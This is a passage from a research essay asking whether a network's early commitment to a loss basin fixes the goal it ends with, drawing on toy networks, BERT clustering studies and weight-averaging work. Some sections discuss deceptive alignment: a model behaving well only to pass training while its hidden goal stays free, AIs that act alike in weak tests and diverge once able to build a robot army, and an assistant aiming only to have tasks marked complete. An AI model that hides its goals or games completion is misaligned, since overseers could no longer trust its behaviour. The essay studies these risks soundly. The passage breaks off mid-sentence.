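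Hebbar and Hubinger also offer a simpler framing based on how well the middle of a run predicts its end (consistency over time) and how well one run predicts the result of another with slightly different settings (consistency between runs). Calling path dependence "high" or "low" assumes that more of one kind of consistency means less of the other, which they leave open.

Goals could form early or late in training, and separate runs could end with the same goal or different ones, in any combination. Agents might pick up one of two goals by chance in the first tenth of training and keep it, so that each agent's goal is stable but runs differ. They might pass through various goals and all arrive at the same one late. They might all learn the same goal at the start and never lose it. Or noise near the end of training might lead different runs to different goals. So we can't conclude when goals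 formed from the fact that runs finish alike, and even if goals form early in one laboratory's runs, another laboratory's runs may form different ones.

### A measure of goal commitment

Let g be the goal readout of a finished run, expressed as a number, and let θ_t be the checkpoint at step t, including anything the optimizer carries forward. Define

C(t) = Var(E[g | θ_t]) / Var(g)

Here E[g | θ_t] is the average readout over all the ways in which training could continue from that checkpoint. The numerator is the variance of these averages from one checkpoint to another, and the denominator is the variance of the readout over all finished runs. The total variance splits exactly into two parts:

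Var(g) = Var(E[g | θ_t]) + E[Var(g | θ_t)]

The last term is the average variance among copies of the same checkpoint, so C(t) is the share of the variation in final goals that the checkpoint already accounts for. It lies between 0 and 1.

Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors, all of which are red in training. In the test mazes, the doors are blue and some other objects are red. Let g be the share of test mazes in which the fully trained agent goes to a red object. Suppose a researcher takes a checkpoint at step t from each of four runs and trains several copies of each checkpoint to completion.

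- In one case, the copies average 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, and each copy lies 0.1 from its checkpoint's average. The overall average is 0.5, so each checkpoint's average is 0.4 away from it and the variance between checkpoints is 0.4² = 0.16. The variance among copies is 0.1² = 0.01. C(t) is 0.16/0.17, or about 0.94.
- In the other case, all four checkpoints average 0.5, with half of each one's copies at 0.9 and half at 0.1. The variance between checkpoints is 0, the variance among copies is 0.16, and C(t) is 0.

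The finished agents vary about equally in the two cases, so testing them without considering their origins would hardly distinguish a goal that was nearly settled at step t from one that was still far from settled.

C(t) is also the largest share of the variance in g that any probe or behavioural test of the checkpoint can explain, because the conditional average is the prediction with the lowest expected squared error. Real tests will usually explain less. If the checkpoint includes everything that affects the rest of the run apart from fresh randomness, C(t) can never fall as training continues, even if the agent's visible preferences keep reversing.

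The measure compares averages, so it can't distinguish a checkpoint whose copies all finish at 0.5 from one whose copies finish at 0.9 and 0.1. Random variation in the test results also inflates the measured variance among copies. If an agent goes to the red object 90 per cent of the time, testing it on ten mazes would add a noise variance of about 0.009, almost as much as the real variance among copies in the first case. Testing it on 100 mazes would reduce this to 0.0009. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) deals with a similar problem by splitting the variation in trained agents' scores into the effects of the training seed, the test map, the combination of the two, and evaluation noise.

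### Early, overdetermined and resistant goals

If every run finishes with g = 0.9, Var(g) is zero and C(t) is undefined (0/0). Such a goal is overdetermined, because the data, objective and architecture lead to it whatever the seed. One can predict it before training starts, so the checkpoint adds nothing. The CoinRun agents, which consistently ran to the right across seeds, may be close to this case.

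A goal can be overdetermined, meaning that every run ends with it, and still form late. Hebbar and Hubinger describe a hypothetical training run in which features that seemed stable disappear near the end, when a new component replaces them. If this happened in every run, all the runs would end with the same goal, but a check halfway through would find a different one. A goal is committed early only if runs can end with different goals and most of that difference is already fixed at an early step.

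The two cases also call for different remedies. If a bad goal is committed early, a developer could discard the run and try another seed, or choose a better checkpoint. If the goal is overdetermined, every seed leads to it, so the developer would have to change the training itself.

A resistant goal survives training towards something else. C(t) doesn't measure this, because it compares copies that all finish the planned training. Suppose that C(t) for the red-seeking agents reaches 0.94 a tenth of the way through training, and that developers later train one of the finished agents in mazes with blue doors. If a few hundred steps are enough to make it seek the doors, its goal was committed early but easy to change. Another agent might start seeking red only in the last steps of training and still do so after a million steps with blue doors. To measure resistance, researchers would have to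 specify the new training and record how far g moves and how long that takes.

If the mazes with blue doors were part of the plan from the start, the run ends after them, and g should be taken from that later point. The same checkpoint could then have a C(t) near 1 for the goal at the end of the first stage and near 0 for the goal at the end of the second.

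## The inference from basin to goal, premise by premise

The branching experiment can date both basin commitment and goal commitment, so it is tempting to read one from the other. If networks in the same basin also had the same goal, a partly trained network that had committed to a basin would already determine the goal of the finished one. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. Early in training, a network commits to a basin.
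2. Networks in one basin compute nearly the same function on the training data.
3. They therefore behave alike out of distribution.
4. Networks that behave alike out of distribution have the same goal.
5. Later training stages neither take the network out of its basin nor change its goal inside it.

If all five hold, the finished system's goal is settled early.

*Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, a 2023 forum post, explicitly infers shared behaviour from a shared basin. It argues that a training process has little path dependence if it always produces linearly connected models, because connected models seem to rely on similar mechanisms (the input features a network uses for its answer) and to generalize in similar ways. As a possible cause, the post suggests that in a model with long pretraining, one set of features probably stands out as the most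 useful for a new task, so every fine-tuning run adopts it.

The post is about fine-tuning in general, not goals. It also predicted that the largest language models of its day would not meet the condition, because their pretraining stopped long before they converged. Kwok and colleagues' MultiBERT results fit this suggested cause poorly, since the longest pretraining led to the highest barriers on two of the five tasks.

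### Agreement on the training data

The evidence for early commitment (premise 1) is good for small image classifiers under ordinary training noise and weaker in other settings. The rest of the argument must also use the same loss and data that define the basin.

When the loss is close to zero, networks agree on the training data (premise 2) because each gives nearly the desired output. This agreement doesn't depend on sharing a basin, since two networks on opposite sides of a high barrier agree just as closely if both fit the data.

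Two classifiers with equal losses can disagree more often when their error rates are higher. If each is wrong on 1 per cent of the examples, they can disagree on at most 2 per cent, but if each is wrong on 20 per cent, they can disagree on up to 40 per cent.

A small barrier doesn't guarantee similar performance either. In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) trained two copies of a classifier from the same starting weights on different parts of a dataset. In some cases the loss rose only slightly along the line between their final weights, but accuracy there fell by up to 15 per cent.

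In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger assumes that training runs converge to the same behaviour on the training data. He leaves open whether they arrive at the same algorithm and generalize in the same way. The dispute is therefore mostly about the step from behaviour on the training data to behaviour in new situations (premise 3).

### One basin, opposite answers

A network with two weights is enough to show that this step can fail. It takes two numbers and computes

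f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Throughout training the two inputs are equal, x₁ = x₂ = x, and the desired output is x₁. In CoinRun terms, x₁ could be the direction of the coin and x₂ the direction of the end of the level, which always coincided in training. The loss on one example is

L = ½ (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² x²

The loss is zero wherever w₁ + w₂ = 1, which is a straight line in the plane of weights. It is also convex, so no barrier separates any two settings of the weights. So there is only one basin, and every run is committed to it before the first step.

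On the input (1, −1), the coin is to the right and the end of the level is to the left. The weights (1, 0) output +1, toward the coin, and the weights (0, 1) output −1, toward the end of the level. The two networks move in opposite directions even though both fit the training data perfectly and lie in the same basin.

Gradient descent never changes the network's output on (1, −1), which is w₁ − w₂. The derivative of the loss with respect to either weight is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)x², so every step changes both weights by the same amount and their difference keeps its initial value. A run that starts with a difference of d finishes at w₁ = (1 + d)/2 and w₂ = (1 − d)/2, whatever the order of the training examples.

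In this network, behaviour off the training data is settled at initialization, just as the basin is. A defender might say that the timing came out right even though the basin doesn't reveal which behaviour to expect. A small change breaks the timing too. Suppose that each step also adds a little independent random noise, of variance ε², to each weight. Training corrects the noise in w₁ + w₂, but nothing corrects the noise in w₁ − w₂, whose variance grows by 2ε² per step. If all runs start from the same weights and last T steps, the share of the final variation in answers that a checkpoint at step t accounts for is

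C(t) = 2ε²t / 2ε²T = t/T

Halfway through training, only half of the variation is settled, although the basin was settled at step 0. Ordinary batch noise would not have this effect here, because it comes from the same examples and also moves both weights together. The calculation shows what can happen when a disturbance moves the weights in a direction that does not affect the training loss.

Weight decay, by contrast, shrinks w₁ − w₂ by a constant factor at every step, so all runs drift towards equal weights and an answer of 0. Whether the starting point matters can thus depend on whether the optimizer uses weight decay. Similarly, a questioner at Hubinger's talk reported that grokking, in which a network suddenly learns a general rule long after memorizing its training examples, didn't happen without weight decay.

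Training on one new example can change the network's answer. Suppose the network at (0, 1), which follows the wall, is trained on the input (1, −1) with the desired output 1. Each step raises w₁ and lowers w₂ by the same amount. With a learning rate of 0.1, the answer turns from negative to positive after four steps, and the weights then approach (1, 0). Their sum stays at 1, so the loss on the original data stays at zero and the network never leaves its first basin.

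A wide basin might therefore be a reason to think that behaviour can still change. In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger say that one possible reason for low path dependence is that many low-loss paths connect dissimilar solutions.

Hubinger's talk describes what could be a much larger version of the same flat direction. If a model behaves well only to get through training, its training loss is the same whether its ultimate goal is to get gold coins, stamps or paperclips. Gradient descent then puts no pressure on the goal to change, apart from the effect of regularization such as weight decay. A straight line of low loss may or may not join models with such different goals.

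### From behaviour to goals, and through later training

Behaving alike implies having the same goal (premise 4) only if the comparison includes situations in which the possible goals conflict. Hubinger borrows an analogy from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, in which three people follow the Bible to the letter. One has the same values as God, another wants to do whatever the Bible tells people to do, and the third only wants to stay out of Hell. They behave the same way as long as the Bible is genuine and Hell is a threat. An observer would have to give them a forged Bible or remove the threat of Hell to tell them apart.

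Developers may be unable to test a capable AI system in the situations that matter. Hebbar and Hubinger imagine AIs that learn to automate a factory and eventually become capable of building a robot army. Two such systems could behave alike in every test developers gave them while they were weak, then behave differently once they could build the army.

Premise 4 would be easier to defend if it required networks to behave alike in every possible situation, including the robot army. If a goal is a pattern of choices, the premise would then be true almost by definition. But premise 3 would also have to hold in all those situations, even though researchers measured the basin only on the training data. Narrowing the set of situations makes premise 3 easier to believe but premise 4 harder to believe.

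Premise 5 claims that later training keeps the network in the basin and doesn't push it along directions that the earlier loss left free. The two-weight network shows that the first part can hold without the second, since training on the extra example reversed its behaviour but left it in the original basin. Someone defending the premise for a real system would need separate evidence for each part.

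Even without a change of objective, an early basin would predict the final goal poorly if a late component replaced earlier ones, as in Hebbar and Hubinger's hypothetical training run. They speculate that general-purpose reasoning machinery might replace earlier components because it handles more cases with fewer weights.

### Two basins, identical behaviour

The inference also fails in the other direction, because networks in separate basins can behave identically. Take a network with one input and two neurons:

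f(x) = a₁ · relu(b₁x) + a₂ · relu(b₂x)

The function relu leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With (a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂) = (1, 1, −1, −1), the network computes relu(x) − relu(−x), which equals x for every x. Swapping the two neurons gives the weights (−1, −1, 1, 1) and the same function.

Halfway between these two settings, all four weights are zero and the network outputs 0 for every input. At point α on the line, it computes (2α − 1)²x. If the desired output is x and the training inputs are 1 and −1, the mean squared error is zero at both ends and 1 in the middle. The barrier is therefore 1, yet the two networks give the same output for every input, so no behavioural test could show a difference in their goals.

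A defender can reply that networks differing only in neuron order should count as one, and realign the neurons before measuring the barrier. Realigning removes the barrier in this example, but not in every case. Ainsworth and colleagues built two networks by hand that classify whether a point in a square lies in its top left quarter. One tests the vertical position in its first layer and the horizontal position in its second, and the other runs these tests in the opposite order. Working through their weights shows that the two networks give the same output at every point in the square, but none of the four possible neuron reorderings removes the barrier between them.

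Real architectures have other ways to change the weights without changing the function. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) mentions orthogonal reparametrizations, which in effect rotate a layer's internal numbers and then undo the rotation. According to *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025), transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have symmetries beyond reordering.

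Entezari and colleagues conjecture that if a network is wide enough, runs from nearly every random seed share one basin once their neurons are reordered to match. If they are right, premise 3 implies that these runs behave alike out of distribution. So if runs of such a network generalize differently depending on the seed, either the conjecture or the premise must be false.

As a matter of logic, then, a shared basin is neither necessary nor sufficient for a shared goal.

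### The defender's reply

A defender of the argument can accept both toy networks and still make a weaker claim. Gradient descent finds only some of the existing solutions, and among those, networks that share a basin might usually generalize in the same way. Sharing a basin would then be good evidence of shared generalization, even though it doesn't guarantee it.

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) provides some theoretical support. Under its definition, two networks are mechanistically similar if both are unaffected by the same set of changes to the input, such as a new background behind an object. Its main conjecture is that two solutions rely on different mechanisms if no low-loss straight line joins them, even after allowing for symmetries. The argument needs connected networks to share a mechanism, but the conjecture doesn't imply this, so one basin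 could contain many mechanisms even if the conjecture is true.

An appendix to the paper has a theorem in the useful direction, for a simplified network with one hidden layer. The training data contain several features that each predict the label perfectly. A feature is simple if a single cut separates the labels, and more complex if it takes several cuts. The proof has three steps:

1. If a line of zero loss joins two networks that fit the data perfectly, the same neurons must be active in both on every training input.
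2. Gradient descent leads a network to rely on the simplest predictive feature available in its training data.
3. Features of different complexity switch neurons on for different shares of the inputs, so two networks relying on such features can't match neuron for neuron, even after reordering.

Connected networks must therefore rely on equally complex features, but the features themselves may differ. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They note that solutions of a linear system can be mixed freely whatever their mechanisms, and this applies to the two-weight network because it is a linear system.

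They nevertheless regard these exceptions as "practically not feasible", because gradient descent tends to use all equally simple features at once instead of choosing one. The two-weight network partly supports this view. If both weights start near zero, they finish near (½, ½), and a run reaches (1, 0) or (0, 1) only if its weights started exactly 1 apart.

Suppose the network controls a character that goes right when the output is positive and left when it is negative. On the input (1, −1), the character's direction depends on the sign of the initial difference between the two weights, however small that difference is. If both starting weights come from the same random distribution, half of the runs will follow the coin and half the wall. Weight decay shrinks the difference but never reverses its sign. Averaging over features therefore produces similar outputs in different runs, but those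 outputs can still lead to opposite actions.

Hepburn and colleagues offer more direct evidence that classifiers from the same basin make the same mistakes more often than classifiers from different basins. This is the sort of regularity the defender has in mind, though it concerns errors in labelling images. The basin may not be the cause, because small learning rates and large batches generally made copies more alike and also favoured a shared basin. Networks could also share a basin without having similar weights. Some simple networks had no barrier between them although their weight vectors were nearly at right angles.

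A remark in Hubinger's talk seems to help the defender. A questioner asked whether "model space" meant the functions that networks compute or their weights. Hubinger answered that there was "not quite a one to one mapping" between the two, because a network can implement the same function in several ways, but that it was "pretty close". By a function, he meant the network's behaviour on all inputs, not just the training data.

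The remark is reasonable, apart from the enormous number of reorderings it ignores. But it links individual settings of the weights to functions, and a basin contains a continuous range of settings. In the two-weight network, every pair of weights computes a different function, yet the basin still contains networks that give opposite answers.

The defender's claim is therefore empirical, and testing it requires checking whether two networks from the same basin share a goal more often than two networks picked at random from all runs. Suppose that 90 per cent of all runs produce agents that seek red objects and 10 per cent produce agents that seek doors. Two runs picked at random would have the same goal 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If pairs from the same basin also agreed 82 per cent of the time, knowing the basin would not help predict the goal.

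## Evidence that separate basins hold different ways of solving a task

If early commitment to a basin means that a network's goals are settled early, networks from the same basin should behave alike out of distribution more often than networks picked at random. The most direct test so far used language models fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

### One hundred copies of BERT

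In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early Google language model, 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Every run began from the same pretrained weights and went through the same examples three times. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the final classifying layer.

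The models behaved very similarly on new pairs of the same kind. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6 to 84.8 per cent, and two models gave the same label to an average of 93.1 per cent of the pairs.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a diagnostic set that exposes three shortcuts:

- **Lexical overlap:** a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. From "The doctor was paid by the actor", a model using this shortcut concludes that the doctor paid the actor.
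- **Subsequence:** a sentence implies any unbroken stretch of itself. From "The doctor near the actor danced", the model concludes that the actor danced.
- **Constituent:** a sentence implies every complete grammatical unit within it. From "If the artist slept, the actor ran", the model concludes that the artist slept.

Where a shortcut gave the right answer, every model scored at least 93 per cent. Where lexical overlap gave the wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 5 to 55 per cent, with a mean of 28. On the simplest of these tests, which swap the subject and object of a short sentence, it ranged from 0 to 66 per cent. Where the other two shortcuts gave the wrong answer, no model scored above 14 per cent for subsequence or 24 per cent for constituent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so even the best models had only partly overcome one shortcut.

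McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss surface has many local minima that attract training equally, so random differences between runs determine which one each run reaches. They did not examine the surface directly.

### Two clusters of models

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) examined this in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, using the same 100 models. They first compared the five models that did best on the lexical overlap tests with the five that did worst. Judged by the loss on ordinary MNLI examples, models within each group were linearly connected, but a barrier separated the two groups. Ainsworth and colleagues' matching method left the neurons in their original order, so a simple reordering probably doesn't explain the barrier. The barrier was surprising because the fine-tuned image classifiers in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* had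 generally shared a basin.

To compare all the models at once, Juneja and colleagues introduced the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any part of the line between two networks:

CG(A, B) = max of barrier(P, Q) over all points P and Q on the line from A to B

The ordinary barrier can be zero even when the loss has a hump between two dips. If the loss at five evenly spaced points on a line is 0.5, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5, the barrier is zero because the loss never exceeds the endpoints' average of 0.5. But the loss climbs from 0.2 to 0.4 between the second and fourth points, so the convexity gap is 0.2. Clusters based on the convexity gap correlated more strongly with accuracy on the lexical overlap tests, at more than 0.65, compared with 0.49 (ignoring the sign) for clusters based on the ordinary barrier.

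The researchers grouped models with small gaps between them, which split the MNLI models into clusters of 88 and 12. They also fine-tuned 100 BERTs on QQP, where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, and again found two clusters. QQP's diagnostic set, PAWS-QQP, contains pairs of questions with the same words in a different order. The table gives each cluster's average ± the standard deviation among its models. The QQP scores are F1 scores, which penalize both missed duplicates and false alarms.

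| Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, ordinary examples (accuracy, %) | 84.4 ± 0.2 | 83.9 ± 0.2 |
| HANS, where lexical overlap fails (accuracy, %) | 30.1 ± 11.0 | 9.6 ± 3.3 |
| QQP, ordinary examples (F1) | 0.879 ± 0.001 | 0.872 ± 0.002 |
| PAWS-QQP (F1) | 0.436 ± 0.005 | 0.424 ± 0.004 |

The 12 MNLI models in the smaller cluster treat a sentence largely as an unordered bag of words. Those in the larger cluster use grammatical structure, but this leads to a different shortcut, because they tend to predict that a sentence implies each of its grammatical units. The smaller cluster's models tend to avoid this mistake, probably because they have not learned the structure it depends on. So the two basins hold different imperfect strategies, although Juneja and colleagues call the models that do well on a diagnostic set "generalizing" and the others "heuristic".

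On a third task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, 47 of 48 models had hardly any barriers between them. The remaining model formed a cluster by itself and outperformed all the others on sentences from new sources.

We can run the defender's test with the MNLI figures in the table. Two models picked at random from all 100 typically differ by about 17 percentage points (root mean square) on the lexical overlap tests. Two models from the smaller cluster differ by about 5 points, but two from the larger cluster still differ by about 16. Sharing a basin is therefore informative about behaviour for the smaller basin, but hardly at all for the larger one. Cluster membership accounts for about 29 per cent of the variance in these scores.

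*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes sorting the 100 models by lexical overlap score as essentially equivalent to sorting them by connectivity. That is too strong, because the scores vary a lot within the larger cluster. Juneja and colleagues also note that models near the larger cluster's boundary behave a little more like the heuristic models.

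### Whether a run stays in its cluster

Juneja and colleagues tested whether heuristic models just need more training to reach the other basin. They measured convexity gaps on QQP at three stages of fine-tuning. Heuristic models near the boundary moved towards the larger cluster, but models near the centre of either cluster moved closer to that centre. They concluded that basins can trap a training run, and that researchers may be able to predict a model's final heuristics early in training.

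This is the closest these experiments come to evidence of early commitment in behaviour, but the researchers present the prediction only as a possibility and report no success rate for it. They also followed each run along a single path instead of training several copies of a partly trained model, so they could not count how often such copies would end with the same heuristic. "Early" here means early in a short fine-tuning run, after pretraining.

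Other results suggest that heuristics can change late in fine-tuning. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) used the standard three passes through MNLI, but mentions that training for more than ten significantly improves BERT's performance on HANS. It doesn't say whether the models changed basin or improved within one.

Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, saw large changes within single runs when they fine-tuned OPT, a family of open language models, on as few as 16 examples. Many runs on MNLI passed through a checkpoint that did well on the lexical overlap part of HANS, but the last checkpoint usually did poorly. Testing the model only at the earlier checkpoint would therefore have given a misleading picture of the final model.

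### Other explanations for the clusters

The clusters also differ on ordinary examples, so some runs may just have learned the task less well. On QQP, the clusters' average performance differs more on ordinary examples (by seven standard deviations of the larger cluster) than on the diagnostic set, PAWS-QQP (by 2.4). Juneja and colleagues accept that PAWS-QQP may not capture the real difference between the QQP basins.

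For MNLI, they reply that even the best model in the smaller cluster is 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's average on the lexical overlap tests, but only 1 below it on ordinary examples. That difference is small, and it reverses when the two clusters' averages are compared: the smaller cluster's is 1.9 below on the overlap tests and 2.5 below on ordinary examples. The constituent tests are better evidence. Models that do well on them tend to do worse on ordinary examples, which is hard to explain if the clusters differ only in quality.

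The distance between two models' weights also sorted the models well, and Juneja and colleagues leave open whether differences in strategy correlate with this distance rather than with the barrier.

The split also depends on how the model is trained. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer. When Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned it on MNLI, it did much better on the lexical overlap tests and showed no clear clusters. BERT's clusters mostly disappeared when the researchers trained the classifying layer before the rest of the network. But the scores on the lexical overlap tests changed only slightly, so much of the variety in behaviour must have survived without the clusters.

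The two strategies may share parts. *The Heuristic Core* (2024) reports that switching off a single attention head (a component that combines information from different words) cut a fine-tuned BERT's performance on subject-object swaps by more than 40 per cent. It concludes that the heads that produce more complex behaviour rely on a core of heads that compute simple shortcuts. A model that has partly overcome a shortcut may therefore still contain it.

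### Image classifiers with a planted cue

In the BERT experiments, the researchers had to infer afterwards what each model relied on. Lubana and colleagues instead planted a known shortcut in the training data. They added a 3 × 3 pixel box to CIFAR-10 pictures, and the box's position indicated the category. In a CIFAR-100 version, the box's colour indicated the first digit of the category's number and its position indicated the second. Networks learned to use the box more readily than the objects.

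They counted a network as invariant to a change in the input if the change, averaged over all its possible settings, did not raise the loss. To see which features a network used, they tested it on pictures with no box, with a box in a random place, and with the box for a different category.

They found no straight line of low loss between a network that relied on the box and one that ignored it, even after reordering the neurons, but simple curved low-loss paths did connect them.

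Next, they took networks that relied on the box and fine-tuned them on pictures without it. At small and medium learning rates, the network usually stayed linearly connected to its original version and followed the box again when it reappeared. At a large learning rate, a barrier formed between the two versions and the network stopped relying on the box. But if the box had identified the category in every original training picture, the network had learned nothing about the objects, so fine-tuning changed its mechanism and produced a barrier even at a small learning rate.

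Connectivity-based fine-tuning uses this pattern to change a network's mechanism on purpose. It adds two terms to the loss on clean pictures. One raises the loss, up to a set limit, along the straight line back to the original network. The other makes the network's average internal response to each category the same with and without the box. The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning at a medium learning rate, using 2,500 clean pictures. All figures are percentages. In the last column, an answer counts as right if it matches the box, so lower is better.

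| Network and method | No box | Matching box | Random box | Box on a picture from another category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, box in 60% of training pictures: ordinary | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| The same: connectivity-based | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.75 |
| CIFAR-100, box in 90% of training pictures: ordinary | 25.2 | 79.2 | 9.79 | 57.9 |
| The same: connectivity-based | 28.5 | 72.9 | 23.2 | 46.0 |

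On CIFAR-10, the method almost completely removed the network's reliance on the box, with little loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-100, with the box in 90 per cent of the pictures, the network still often relied on it. Even the CIFAR-10 result does not isolate the barrier's effect on the mechanism, because the second term directly trains the network to ignore the box. Lubana and colleagues found that the method needed both terms.

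### Which way the implication runs

These results fit Lubana and colleagues' conjecture that disconnected networks use different mechanisms, but inferring a network's goal from its basin requires the converse, that connected networks use the same mechanisms. In the fine-tuning experiments, networks that stayed connected generally kept relying on the box, but there were exceptions. The abstract of *Mechanistic Lens on Mode Connectivity*, an earlier version of the work, stated the converse outright, which may explain why readers often interpret the finding that way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns against that interpretation.

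### Kirk's argument about large language models

Robert Kirk's 2023 post, *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, combined these papers into a prediction about the large language models of the time:

1. Fine-tuned copies of BERT often lie in separate basins, while fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa and T5, which had much longer pretraining, tend to be connected.
2. Connected models use similar mechanisms and generalize in similar ways.
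3. Fine-tuning is therefore less path dependent the closer pretraining has come to convergence.
4. The largest language models pass through their data only about once, and so stop far from convergence.
5. Fine-tuning them with different seeds will therefore produce models that use different mechanisms and generalize differently.

If Kirk was right, developers could not predict from the training process alone how a fine-tuned model would generalize, and might have to examine its internals. Kirk also expected models trained on more data for their size, such as LLaMA, to give more consistent results than GPT-3. Kirk wrote the post in about two hours and said that experiments could test its claims.

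The first step overstates the RoBERTa result. Juneja and colleagues found no clear clusters among their RoBERTa models, but the barriers between them were about as large as those between the BERT models. The second step relies on the converse of Lubana and colleagues' conjecture. The third fits poorly with the MultiBERT and OLMo results, in which longer pretraining sometimes made fine-tuning less stable. Kirk also warned that a high learning rate could push models into separate basins, but according to *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?* (2025), averaging separately trained networks works best at an intermediate level of training noise.

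The conclusion could still be true, since fine-tuning results vary with the seed. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports an accuracy variance of 18.22 over five seeds on one language task, a standard deviation of more than 4 percentage points. But this is variation in accuracy on ordinary test examples, while Kirk's claim is about mechanisms.

*Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) provides closer evidence. It describes fine-tuning CLIP, a pretrained image model, to judge whether two shapes are the same. In the two set-ups that generalized best, most of the five seeds did well on all three out-of-distribution tests, while one or two did much worse on all of them. The runs differed only in the order of their training examples. Separate basins might produce such a gap, but five seeds are few, and a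 difference in accuracy doesn't show whether a loss barrier separates the two groups of runs.

### Evidence from newer and larger models

A commenter on an earlier forum post, *Speculation on path dependance in large language models*, asked whether Juneja and colleagues' result holds for large language models and whether the basins remain stable as models grow. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published answer. Nobody seems to have repeated the clustering on larger language models in 2025 or 2026, though several studies are relevant to parts of these questions.

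Larger models do seem to rely less on the shortcut. Mosbach and colleagues tested OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion weights. When they selected the checkpoints that did best on HANS, most MNLI runs of the three largest models scored at least as well on HANS as on ordinary examples. Results still varied widely between runs, but each run trained on a different set of examples, so the seed alone doesn't account for the variation.

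Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trace the important chance difference to an earlier point in training than Kirk did. They pretrained 278 small transformers, differing only in their random seeds, on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles among four cities. During fine-tuning, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them, while the test mixed the two groups.

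The final pretraining losses were within 5 per cent of one another, yet accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7 to 50 per cent. The fine-tuning seed mattered much less. When Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the models with 14 seeds each, only the models close to the boundary between good and bad results varied much.

To find the cause, they trained two poor models to copy a good model's internal representation of the cities. Accuracy after fine-tuning rose to 27 and 28 per cent. Training them to copy the good model's outputs instead left accuracy at about 7 per cent. They found a similar effect in Pythia language models with 160 million and 410 million weights. In these experiments, much of what determined later generalization was already in place when fine-tuning began, and the pretraining loss barely reflected it.

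Yang and Park attribute the variation to representations and don't mention basins. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, did study straight lines between trained solutions, in 18 language models with up to 27 billion weights. They left each model's weights unchanged and trained a small add-on, one vector per layer, to produce a behaviour such as answering in French or like a pirate. Each line connected add-ons trained with different seeds. The median path kept all of the trained behaviour, even at its weakest point. That counts against separate basins for the same behaviour, but an add-on has far fewer adjustable numbers than a full network, so the result may not hold for full networks. They also scored only the behaviour that training had targeted, so two add-ons could share it and still differ in situations that training never covered.

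Improved matching methods might remove the barrier between the BERT clusters, in which case their different heuristics would be an example of two mechanisms in one basin. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports linear connections between separately pretrained language models of up to about a billion weights. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* also looks for any change of weights that preserves a network's function, whereas Juneja and colleagues considered only reorderings. A broader match seems unlikely to remove the barrier between models that began from the same pretrained weights, but it would be worth testing.

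*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "basin" more loosely, to mean the region around a single model in which random changes to the weights leave a given ability intact. These basins are easier to see in larger models. In some models, the basin for safe behaviour is about as wide as the one for basic abilities, while the one for coding is narrower. These measurements show how robust one model is, but they can't show whether two training runs learned different strategies.

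### A heuristic is not yet a goal

A shortcut for classifying sentences is a proxy, like the CoinRun agent's habit of running right, but it only maps an input to an answer, whereas a goal directs behavior toward one outcome across many situations. A fine-tuned BERT outputs a single label and takes no further action that could bring about an outcome. HANS can therefore show that two models process sentences differently, but not that they have different goals.

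Suppose that two AI assistants both have the goal of sending a receipt to whoever made a payment, and both receive the message "The doctor was paid by the actor." One reads the word order correctly and sends the receipt to the actor, while the other treats the sentence as a bag of words and sends it to the doctor. Their behaviour differs because one has misread the message, much as Arghal and colleagues' navigating model often seemed to go wrong because its picture of the grid was inaccurate. If the second assistant learned of its mistake, the same goal would lead it to send another receipt to the actor.

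Two other assistants might read every sentence in HANS correctly and still have different goals. One's goal might be for the payer to have the receipt, and the other's might only be for the task to be marked as complete. Clustering them by how they read sentences would put them in the same group.

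## Evidence that one basin can hold different behaviours and objectives

The BERT experiments compared networks on opposite sides of a loss barrier. To infer a network's goal from its basin, we also need to know how much networks on the same side can differ. For objectives, the closest thing to a test is to train copies of one model on different rewards and then average their weights.

### Different rewards, one connected region

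Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, wanted a cheap way to adjust a model to different people's preferences. Their method has three steps:

1. Start from one pretrained model and make a copy for each reward.
2. Train each copy with reinforcement learning on its own reward.
3. Mix the weights of the finished copies in whatever proportions suit the user.

If the copies have weights θ₁ to θ_N, the mixture is

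θ_λ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + … + λ_Nθ_N

where no proportion λ is negative and they add up to 1. For the method to work, every reward R_k must satisfy

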